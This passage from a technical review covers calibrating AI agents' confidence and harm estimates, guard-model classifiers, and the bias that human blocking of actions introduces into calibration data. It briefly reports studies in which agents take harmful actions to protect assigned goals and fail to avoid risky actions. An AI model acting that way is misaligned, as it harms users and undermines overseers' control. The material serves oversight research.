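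Shen issued such certificates from 200 questions per dataset. At an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations qualified, the ones described in the previous section. At 10% none did, even though Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.2% on the ARC test questions. Even with a single candidate threshold, 200 accepted questions can certify a 10% limit only if at most 12 answers (6%) are wrong. To certify that limit with an observed error rate of 8.2%, Shen would have needed about 750 questions.

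Trying more thresholds reduces the number of errors that can be allowed, by an amount that is also easy to calculate. At a limit of 20%, 200 accepted questions may contain 30 errors if there is one candidate threshold, but only 24 if there are twenty. Khan and Misri chose thresholds by observed error alone, without this correction. With one threshold on the recalibrated scores, they missed their 10% target in all ten repetitions, though usually not by much.

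#### Certifying that harm is rare

If none of the $n$ cases caused harm, the sum has a single term and the equation becomes $(1-u)^n = \delta$. To bound the harm rate below 1% with 95% confidence, a user needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1$$

or 299 independent cases without harm. One harmful case raises the requirement to 473. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases without harm, and choosing among ten thresholds at the 1% limit requires 528 above the chosen one.

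A safe agent can fail this test. If the true harm rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the chance of 299 cases without harm is $0.995^{299}$, or 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 74%. Anyone planning a certificate should therefore collect many more cases than the minimum, and must fix the number in advance, because adding cases until the bound passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

Independence is hard to achieve with agents. Three hundred deletions in one folder, or 300 attempts at the same task, may contain little more information than one. The certificate also applies only to the average across accepted actions, so a rare type of action can be far more dangerous than the limit suggests.

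### Repeated samples as a substitute for token scores

A user without token probabilities can use the frequency of an answer over repeated samples, as Tian and colleagues did. Ten samples allow only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If the model would give the answer with probability $p$, the standard error of the frequency from $k$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}$$

If an answer has probability $p$, the standard error of its frequency in ten samples is 0.16 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$. Reducing the error at $p = 0.5$ to 0.05 takes 100 samples. An answer with $p = 0.9$ appears in all ten samples 35% of the time, so a frequency of 1 is common even when the model is not certain. A recalibrator can correct for some of this noise, but only if the user takes the same number of samples for new cases as for calibration.

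OpenAI's Chat Completions API allows up to 128 samples in one request and charges for all the tokens they contain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's output tokens at five times the price of its input tokens. For a prompt of 5,000 tokens and a reply of 1,000, ten samples cost 5.5 times as much as one if the service charges for the prompt once, and ten times as much if every sample needs its own request. Discounts for repeated prompts would lower the cost of separate requests.

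The same approach can reduce noise in the stated number. Suppose, as in the first section, a model writes 95 with probability 0.7 and 85 with probability 0.3. The mean is 92, and a single reply has a standard deviation of 4.6 points, while the average of ten replies has a standard error of 1.4. Averaging also breaks up the clusters at round values, as weighting the digits by their token probabilities did, but it requires more replies.

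Sampling works badly for models that nearly always give the same answer. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) sampled each tool call (a structured command that an agent uses to operate software) five times. Two models from a widely used commercial family produced identical calls in 94% to 96% of cases, and agreement among the samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. The AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81 for another family, whose calls varied more. Raising the sampling temperature would produce more variety, but OpenAI doesn't allow users to set it for GPT-6 models when reasoning is on.

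### A second model's log-probabilities

Zhao, Pandey and Misra proposed another substitute, which is to have a second model judge the agent's action and use that model's token probabilities. The second model is usually a small open one that the user runs. It reads the same context and tool descriptions as the agent, together with the proposed call, and provides up to four scores:

- **Verdict:** the probability of "YES" when the prompt asks whether the call is correct, as a share of "YES" and "NO" together.
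- **Likelihood:** how probable the second model finds the argument values in the call, such as a date or an account number.
- **Request contrast:** the log-probability of those values given the full context, minus their log-probability with the user's request removed.
- **Tool choice:** whether the second model prefers the chosen function to similar ones.

Plain likelihood is high for common values whether or not the user asked for them, and the contrast corrects for this. If a value has probability 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it, the contrast is $\log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18$. A value with probability 0.4 with the request and 0.01 without it has a contrast of 3.7, because the request accounts for nearly all of its probability.

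The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3-32B as the second model, next to the agent's own stated confidence.

| Benchmark | Verdict | Likelihood | Request contrast | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, interactive coding | 0.894 | – | – | 0.788 |
| BFCL base, function calls | 0.733 | 0.633 | – | 0.703 |
| BFCL v3, function calls | 0.711 | 0.549 | 0.714 | 0.636 |
| NESTFUL, nested function calls | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
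| BFCL with a required argument missing | 0.517 | 0.573 | – | 0.528 |

No single score is always best. The verdict does well when the whole call is wrong, and likelihood tends to do better when the error is in an argument. An average of the two rankings was never far from the best score, so it is a reasonable choice for users who don't know what kind of error to expect.

The verdict's advantage over stated confidence is often small. Across five pooled datasets with 2,439 calls, the verdict's AUROC was 0.022 higher (95% interval 0.002 to 0.043). The gap was much larger on hard programming problems, where the verdict scored 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence scored 0.598. That comparison covered 139 solutions and used a large open model as the judge, so it doesn't show that a small judge would do as well.

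Zhao, Pandey and Misra had Qwen3-32B judge the same calls using two measures of confidence, a stated number from 0 to 100 and the token probability of its verdict. The token probability had the higher AUROC on all six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18 on five and by 0.02 on the sixth. The model and prompt content were the same, so the difference came from how the researchers measured confidence.

#### Using the score

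The study measured ranking, so its scores still need a recalibrator before anyone can use them as probabilities. The user first needs to check whether likelihood rises or falls with correctness. It was sometimes lower for correct calls than for wrong ones, because the second model favoured a common value where the right one was unusual. Platt scaling can handle this with a negative slope, but isotonic regression would merge nearly all the scores into one value. The direction varied between kinds of task, so the user needs labels from each.

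The second model is fast. One with 14 billion parameters took a median of 123 to 159 milliseconds to score a call on one GPU. It can score the call while the tool runs, but a user who wants to block bad calls has to wait for the score first. The likelihood scores also require the probabilities of text that the second model did not write, which many APIs don't provide, so the user will usually have to host that model.

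When a user accepted only the better-scored half of the calls, accuracy among them rose by 0.05 on BFCL and by 0.16 on xLAM, another function-calling benchmark. When the researchers also showed the agent the score after each step, task success rose from 39.9% to 51.8% on a set of shell-command tasks and from 59.5% to 73.1% on AppWorld. Random numbers worked just as well as the score on AppWorld, so the gain there cannot have come from the information in the score. On the shell tasks, the real score beat random numbers by 7.8 percentage points.

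The method can catch only errors that a reader could find in the call and its context, and the study tested correctness, not harm. In the first section's example of the deleted folder, if nothing in the context mentioned the customer's records, a second model would have been no more likely than the agent to foresee the damage.

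## Evidence from agents on multi-step tasks and harm estimates

The second model in Zhao, Pandey and Misra's method evaluates one tool call at a time. Users often need the probability of another event, such as the agent's whole run succeeding or its next action causing harm. Three studies from 2026 tested scores for whole runs. There is much less evidence on harm, partly because nobody learns whether a blocked action would have been harmful.

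### Why the last step can mislead

In each step of a run, the model writes some text, usually a command for a tool, and gets back a result. Suppose a task has $n$ parts that must all be right, and let $p_t$ be the probability that part $t$ is right. If the parts are independent given the run so far, then

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t \le \min_t p_t$$

If a task requires five steps to succeed, with probabilities 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.98, multiplying them gives a 0.50 chance of overall success, although the last step looks almost certain. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) use this model in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* to explain why confidence read from the last step tends to be too high. The model does not account for recovery, so an agent that notices and repairs an early mistake can do better than the product suggests.

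Token probabilities can't directly replace the $p_t$, because their product shrinks as the output gets longer, however good the work is. Averaging them can hide a low-probability token. If 499 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.10 because the model was guessing which file to open, the average is still 0.988.

The last step may also contain only a command to submit the finished work. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) excluded such steps from their token score because the token probabilities in those steps mostly reflect that the protocol is ending, rather than whether the solution is right.

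### A logistic model with 48 inputs

Zhang and colleagues learned from labelled runs how to combine the steps. They summarised the token probabilities of each run in 48 numbers: 19 describe how confidence changes during the run, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe how stable the probabilities are, and 5 describe the number of steps and their lengths. A logistic regression turns these into a probability of success, which amounts to Platt scaling with 48 inputs instead of one. The regression penalises large weights to avoid overfitting. One version keeps all the inputs, and a reduced version sets many weights to zero.

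The agents wrote Python code to use their tools. The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, on up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a checked subset. The table compares the scores on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

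| Score | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last-step token score, raw | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
| Last-step token score, temperature | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Whole-run average, temperature | 0.077 | 0.691 | 0.136 | 0.643 | 0.433 | 0.570 |
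| Logistic model, reduced | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

Before correction, stated confidence and the last-step token score were about equally good. The study corrected only the token scores, so it doesn't show which would be better if both were corrected.

The large gap on HLE probably comes more from the intercept than from the 48 inputs. At a success rate of 10%, always predicting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.090, which is exactly the reduced model's score. If the agent did succeed on about 10% of these tasks and its raw scores were all above one half, no temperature could have brought ECE below 0.40. Platt scaling of the last-step score would have been a fairer baseline. The AUROC gains on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence for the extra inputs, since an intercept cannot change the ranking.

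Zhang and colleagues prove that conditioning on more features of a run can never raise the Brier score or log loss of the best possible function of those features. But with a few hundred labelled runs, the reduced model, which kept between 5 and 23 inputs on average, had a lower ECE and Brier score than the full one on all eight benchmarks.

The five inputs about the number and length of steps need no token probabilities, so they can be used with text-only APIs. On 3,446 runs pooled from seven benchmarks, these five alone had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.843 for all 48 inputs. Both figures are inflated, because a score can do well on pooled data just by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. On individual benchmarks, the five-input model's AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

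### Platt scaling the average token probability

Mammen and colleagues tested the simplest correction for a whole run, which averages the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote and fits a one-input logistic regression to that average. Their agents used three open coding models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and had up to ten turns to solve each task in a Bash shell (200 tasks), SQL databases (1,014) or Python (971). Programs graded the results. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and task type. For comparison, it includes a constant confidence equal to each combination's success rate.

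| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.223 | 0.5 |
| Mean token probability, Platt-scaled | 0.036 | 0.220 | 0.554 |
| Zhang and colleagues' 48 inputs | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.697 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.042 | 0.179 | 0.761 |

The Platt-scaled average has the lowest ECE of the three real scores but is hardly more informative than the constant. For DeepSeek-Coder on the Python tasks, its ECE was 0.002 and its AUROC was 0.520. Averaging over a whole run seems to discard nearly all the information that distinguishes a good run from a bad one, and no later correction can restore that information.

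The probe in the last row reads the model's internal activations at the end of each action, so it requires access to the weights. The paper also proposes a method based on how activations move during a run. In each combination, the better of these two methods beat scores from token probabilities. The paper describes both methods as consistently better, but the movement-based method alone had the same average AUROC as the 48 inputs, 0.697. The study did not test stated confidence.

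### How tool results change the probability

Suppose a run has a 0.60 probability of success before the agent tests its code. The test passes in 90% of runs that eventually succeed and in 30% of those that eventually fail. A pass multiplies the odds of success by $0.9/0.3 = 3$ and raises the probability to 0.82. A failed test multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.7$ and lowers the probability to 0.18. Even if the original 0.60 was perfectly calibrated, it is out of date after the test. Because the tool writes the test result, token probabilities reflect it only through what the model writes afterwards.

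*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studies a score that can follow these changes. After every action, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B stated the probability that the whole run would succeed. The tasks were household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), text adventure games (TextWorld) and simulated online shopping (WebShop).

In a check on 64 ALFWorld tasks, the untrained agent stated a confidence of exactly 0.50 after its first action in every task when it always chose the most likely token. But its average confidence over the first three actions of each task separated easier tasks from harder ones with an AUROC of 0.825. Hathidara attributes this to the feedback that followed the first action.

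#### Stated confidence against token entropy

Hathidara used recorded runs to compare stated confidence with token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Lower entropy counts as higher confidence. The table gives AUROCs for predicting the run's outcome from a single step, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for accurate stated confidence.

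| Environment | Stated, before | Entropy, before | Stated, after | Entropy, after | Step number and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.667 | 0.722 | 0.399 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.806 | 0.850 | 0.430 | 0.799 |

Before training, the token-based score ranked steps better than stated confidence did in all three environments. Platt scaling with a positive slope would not change this, because it preserves AUROC. However, a missing number counted as 0.50, and on WebShop the untrained agent gave a usable number in only 8% of replies. When only steps with a number were counted, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.610 on ALFWorld and 0.619 on TextWorld, both still below the AUROC of entropy.

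Training reversed the order, partly by making entropy less informative. The last column shows how much of any such result can come from position in the run. A regression using only step number and output length beat trained confidence in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed the part of confidence that those two variables explain, trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while untrained confidence was close to chance.

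#### Training on live runs

Hathidara also trained the agent on live ALFWorld runs with four versions of the reward. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so a constant confidence of 0.057 would have scored 0.054. Hathidara notes that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. In the first three steps, where the base rate was 20.1%, the trained agent's Brier score was between 0.137 and 0.157, a little better than the 0.161 for a constant confidence of 0.201.

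The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but it did not detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Deciding which tasks to delegate requires the first ability, and deciding whether to interrupt a run requires the second. On TextWorld, the second ability did improve in the first three steps, but the trained agent also left out fewer numbers there, and the experiment could not separate the two effects.

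### What exists on harm

All the results above concern task success, as do those in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which applies Platt scaling to the confidence of robot policies. None of the studies discussed here recalibrates an agent's own stated probability that its next action will cause harm and checks the result against real outcomes. Such studies may exist, but for now the case for recalibrating harm estimates rests on the mathematics and on results from related problems.

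The closest example is *NEXUS* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. A logistic regression estimates the plan's risk from nine features, such as its length and whether it contains irreversible steps. Platt scaling reduced the ECE of this estimate about 6.5-fold. The dataset had 428 synthetic plans, with about 60 used to fit the scaling and 64 to test it. With so few plans, even a constant risk estimate would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 if half the plans were unsafe.

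In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026), a language model states a number for each tool call. Its prompt defines 0.0–0.3 as safe operations with minimal impact and 0.85–1.0 as dangerous ones with severe impact. This scale mixes the probability of harm with its size. A 90% chance of losing a temporary file and a 5% chance of losing a customer database could both get a middling score, so there is no single event whose frequency the number should match. The paper also reports how often its method wrongly flags safe cases (36.7% on one benchmark) and misses risky ones (3.9%), but these rates don't give the probability that a flagged call is risky. If 1% of calls were risky, about 2.6% of flagged calls would be.

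*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) separates the probability of a failure from its severity. It estimates the probability that a remembered fact is wrong from the model's stated confidence and other inputs, and corrects the estimate with Platt scaling, beta calibration or isotonic regression. It then converts the result into the probability that a condition for the action fails. Only after that does it consider the severity of failures, such as a message to the wrong recipient. The same design would suit harm estimates, because it would not need a new recalibrator when the user's view of how serious a failure is changes.

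Language models have also estimated risk at a higher level. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models predicted an agent's success rate on security benchmarks, given the results of other agents, with ECEs of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. This is much easier than predicting the effect of one action.

An agent's stated harm estimate may also depend on how the question describes the action. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that models passed more than 98% of tests of general risk knowledge. Their performance fell by more than 23% when they had to identify the same risks in actual runs, and as agents they avoided the risky action less than 26% of the time. Rewriting each run as an abstract description made the risks easier for a model to identify. A recalibrator fitted to estimates from raw logs may therefore not work well on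 estimates from abstract descriptions.

### Token scores from safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, also called guard models, are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Their token score is the probability of the "unsafe" label divided by the combined probability of both labels. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Most were overconfident. WildGuard, one of the best, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 92.8% on prompts written to bypass safety training, but an ECE of 34.9%.

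The researchers fitted one temperature per model on a small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the datasets. For the six models that classify users' prompts, average ECE fell from about 16% to 11% on XSTest but went from 22.0% to 22.1% on the other six prompt datasets. For classifying models' responses, it fell from 21.3% to 19.8%. The paper describes temperature scaling as effective, but these averages suggest that most of the benefit for prompts was limited to XSTest, the dataset used to fit the temperatures.

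Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled data. It measures the model's bias on an input without content, such as a single space, and removes that bias from every score. With two classes, this is like Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept taken from the empty input. Llama-Guard2 gave the space a 98.9% probability of being safe, so the method subtracts 4.5 from the log-odds of "safe", and a prompt originally scored as 98% safe falls to 35%. The method lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, but on responses it raised average ECE across all nine models from 21.3% to 26.4%.

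Recent classifiers can be much better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 8.75% for its own model and notes that some of the strongest classifiers had less reliable confidence. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a classifier that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature reduced to 1.5%. A classifier that reasoned before its verdict gave 99.8% of cases a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless cases, its recall fell to about a tenth of its earlier value.

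#### Confidence in a label is not a probability of harm

Liu and colleagues measured confidence in whichever label the classifier chose, which can hide errors that matter for harm. Suppose a classifier labels 950 actions safe and 50 unsafe, each with 95% confidence. If 20 of the "safe" actions are harmful and 30 of the "unsafe" ones are harmless, it has made 50 mistakes in 1,000, so its confidence in its chosen labels is perfectly calibrated. But only 40% of the actions it flagged are harmful, although it gave each of them a 95% probability of harm. A user who wants harm probabilities should compute the bins and fit the recalibrator on the probability of "unsafe".

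Even then, the label records whether a text breaks a content policy. An agent's command to delete a folder contains nothing offensive, but it can still be harmful, depending on what the folder holds.

### Stated probabilities of phishing

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) recalibrated stated probabilities of harm for emails instead of actions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an email was phishing, and the goal was for at most 1% of legitimate emails to trigger an intervention. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, so temperature scaling and isotonic regression gave the same decisions as the raw numbers. With Claude, all three flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails.

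Sampling error cannot easily explain a rate four times the target. The researchers chose the threshold on 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a true rate of 1% with a standard error of 0.24 percentage points. The more likely cause is that many emails had a value exactly at the threshold and the program flagged them all.

Their alternative, conformal calibration, uses only the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ of known legitimate emails. For a new email with score $s$, it computes

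$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and intervenes if $p$ is at most 0.01. If 15 of 2,000 legitimate emails scored at least as high as the new one, $p$ is $16/2001$, or 0.008. With Claude, this method flagged 0.8% of legitimate emails and caught 87.5% of the malicious ones, compared with 93.8% before. With GPT-4o it caught only 56.4%. Averaging three sampled replies from GPT-4o produced 105 different values and raised the share caught to 73.2%.

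The method suits rare harm because it needs only harmless cases, which are plentiful. But its $p$ is not a probability of harm, and the method gives no guarantee about how many harmful cases get through.

### Blocked actions have no outcome

If the user blocks every action with a stated harm probability above 0.5, there are no outcomes for recalibrating scores above 0.5. The calibration set is still representative below the threshold if the score alone decides which actions run. Usually a reviewer also looks at the action itself when deciding what to run, which biases the calibration set below the threshold too.

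Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 deletions and gives each a 0.20 probability of harm, where harm means that someone later needs the deleted files. Of these deletions, 900 are in cache folders, where the true harm rate is 1%, and 100 are in users' own folders, where it is 50%. A reviewer sees the folder names and blocks 90 of the 100 deletions in users' folders.

| | Actions | Harmful | Harm rate |
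|---|---|---|---|
| All proposed deletions | 1,000 | 59 | 5.9% |
| Deletions that ran | 910 | 14 | 1.5% |
| Deletions that the reviewer blocked | 90 | 45 | 50% |

A recalibrator fitted to the outcomes maps 0.20 to 0.015. That is right for deletions that pass the same review. If the user sees the low number and removes the reviewer to save time, harm becomes almost four times as frequent as the recalibrator predicts. In general,

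$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid s, \text{ran}) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid s) \, \frac{\Pr(\text{ran} \mid s, Y=1)}{\Pr(\text{ran} \mid s)}$$

Here the fraction is $0.237/0.91 = 0.26$. The better the reviewer is at stopping harmful actions, the more the data understate the risk of the agent acting without a reviewer.

Bista and colleagues mention a similar problem. In practice, their legitimate examples would come from emails that a system cleared, an analyst reviewed or a customer confirmed, none of which is a random sample. They suggest matching the calibration set to new cases on visible features or reweighting it. Neither method corrects for information that influenced the reviewer but is missing from the records.

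#### Simulation

Running blocked actions in a copy of the system reveals their outcomes without risk, but only for the kinds of harm the copy can represent. For example, a test server can show that a command deletes a database, but not that a customer needed the data the next morning.

Simulated runs can also end without a usable outcome. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) calculates the rate of harmful actions as the share of runs that reach a resolution times the share of those runs that are harmful, for example $0.768 \times 0.590 = 0.453$. In a simulated mailbox, 25 of the 94 scenarios had no resolved run, so their harmful share was undefined.

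#### Expert labels

Experts can judge whether a blocked action would have been harmful, but when harm is rare, small error rates matter a great deal. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and an expert recognises 90% of them, while wrongly calling 2% of harmless actions harmful. The labels then show a harm rate of

$$0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02 = 0.029$$

which is nearly three times too high. The 90–95% agreement between Zhang and colleagues' grader and human experts may be good enough for success rates near one half. It would not be for harm at 1%.

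If experts also label actions that ran, without seeing the outcomes, the user can estimate both error rates and correct for them. In the example, $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.90 - 0.02)$ gives back 0.01. The correction assumes that experts have the same error rates on blocked actions, which are probably harder to judge.

#### Randomised review

The user can also let a random share of blocked actions run, if they can undo the effects. In the example, the user might keep temporary copies of the files and carry out 10% of the 90 blocked deletions. On average 4.5 of those nine would prove harmful. Each one stands for ten blocked actions, so the estimated total is $14 + 4.5 \times 10 = 59$, the correct figure. To fit a recalibrator, the user weights each outcome by $1/e_i$, where $e_i$ is the probability that the action would run:

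$$\min_f \sum_{i \,:\, \text{ran}} \frac{1}{e_i} \, \ell\big(f(s_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual loss, and $e_i$ is 1 for actions the reviewer approved and 0.1 for those the reviewer blocked. With only nine sampled deletions, the standard error of the estimated harm rate is about 1.5 percentage points.

Of the three remedies, only this one yields real outcomes from a sample with known selection probabilities. It cannot cover irreversible or high-stakes actions, because $e_i$ must stay at zero for them and no weight can replace the missing data. For those actions, the user has to rely on simulation and experts, and should treat the corrected number as less certain. Random checks are also worthwhile on approved actions with low harm estimates, because unnoticed harm would otherwise enter the calibration set as a 0.

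### Steps of one run are not separate cases

If every step is labeled with its run's outcome, 100 runs of 20 steps produce 2,000 rows but only 100 independent labels. Hathidara therefore computed intervals for the live experiments by resampling whole tasks, and warned that the intervals for recorded runs, computed by resampling steps, were too narrow.

Harm labels can differ within a run, so the effective sample size shrinks less than it would if every action in a run had the same label. A common approximation divides the number of actions by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of actions per run and $\rho$ is the correlation between their labels. With 20 actions per run and a correlation of 0.2, 2,000 actions provide about as much information as 417 independent ones.

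Long runs also contribute more steps to the fitting data than short ones. In Hathidara's live experiment, the untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of runs, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were about four times as long. A recalibrator fitted to all steps would use a base rate of 5.7% and estimate far too low a chance of success at the start of a run. Fitting separate recalibrators for early and late steps, or using one step per run, avoids this.

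### When the agent's tasks change

In Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests, a logistic model fitted on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, ranked HLE runs as well as one fitted on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645 and 0.644), but it was much worse calibrated (ECE 0.504, compared with 0.031). The signs of a failing run seem to be similar on both tasks, but the base rate is different.

If only the base rate has changed, correcting the intercept is enough. Suppose the agent succeeded on 80% of its old tasks and succeeds on 10% of its new ones. The log-odds of the base rate have fallen by 3.58, and subtracting 3.58 from the log-odds of each corrected score turns a 0.90 into 0.20. Estimating one new base rate takes far fewer labels than fitting a new map. Correcting only the intercept fails if the new tasks also change how scores relate to outcomes. On GPQA, for example, the model fitted on SimpleQA had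 an ECE of 0.304 and an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.102 and 0.706 for a model fitted on GPQA itself.

Training on more varied tasks helps somewhat. A model fitted on seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that need several tools, while one fitted on GAIA itself had 0.142. But the seven-benchmark model was worse on Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and AUROC (0.647 against 0.686). Always answering 0.5 would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

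Recalibration can change which tasks users give the agent. If low harm estimates prove reliable on routine file operations, users will probably give the agent riskier work, which the calibration set does not cover. Randomised checks that continue after deployment provide labels from the new work as it arrives.
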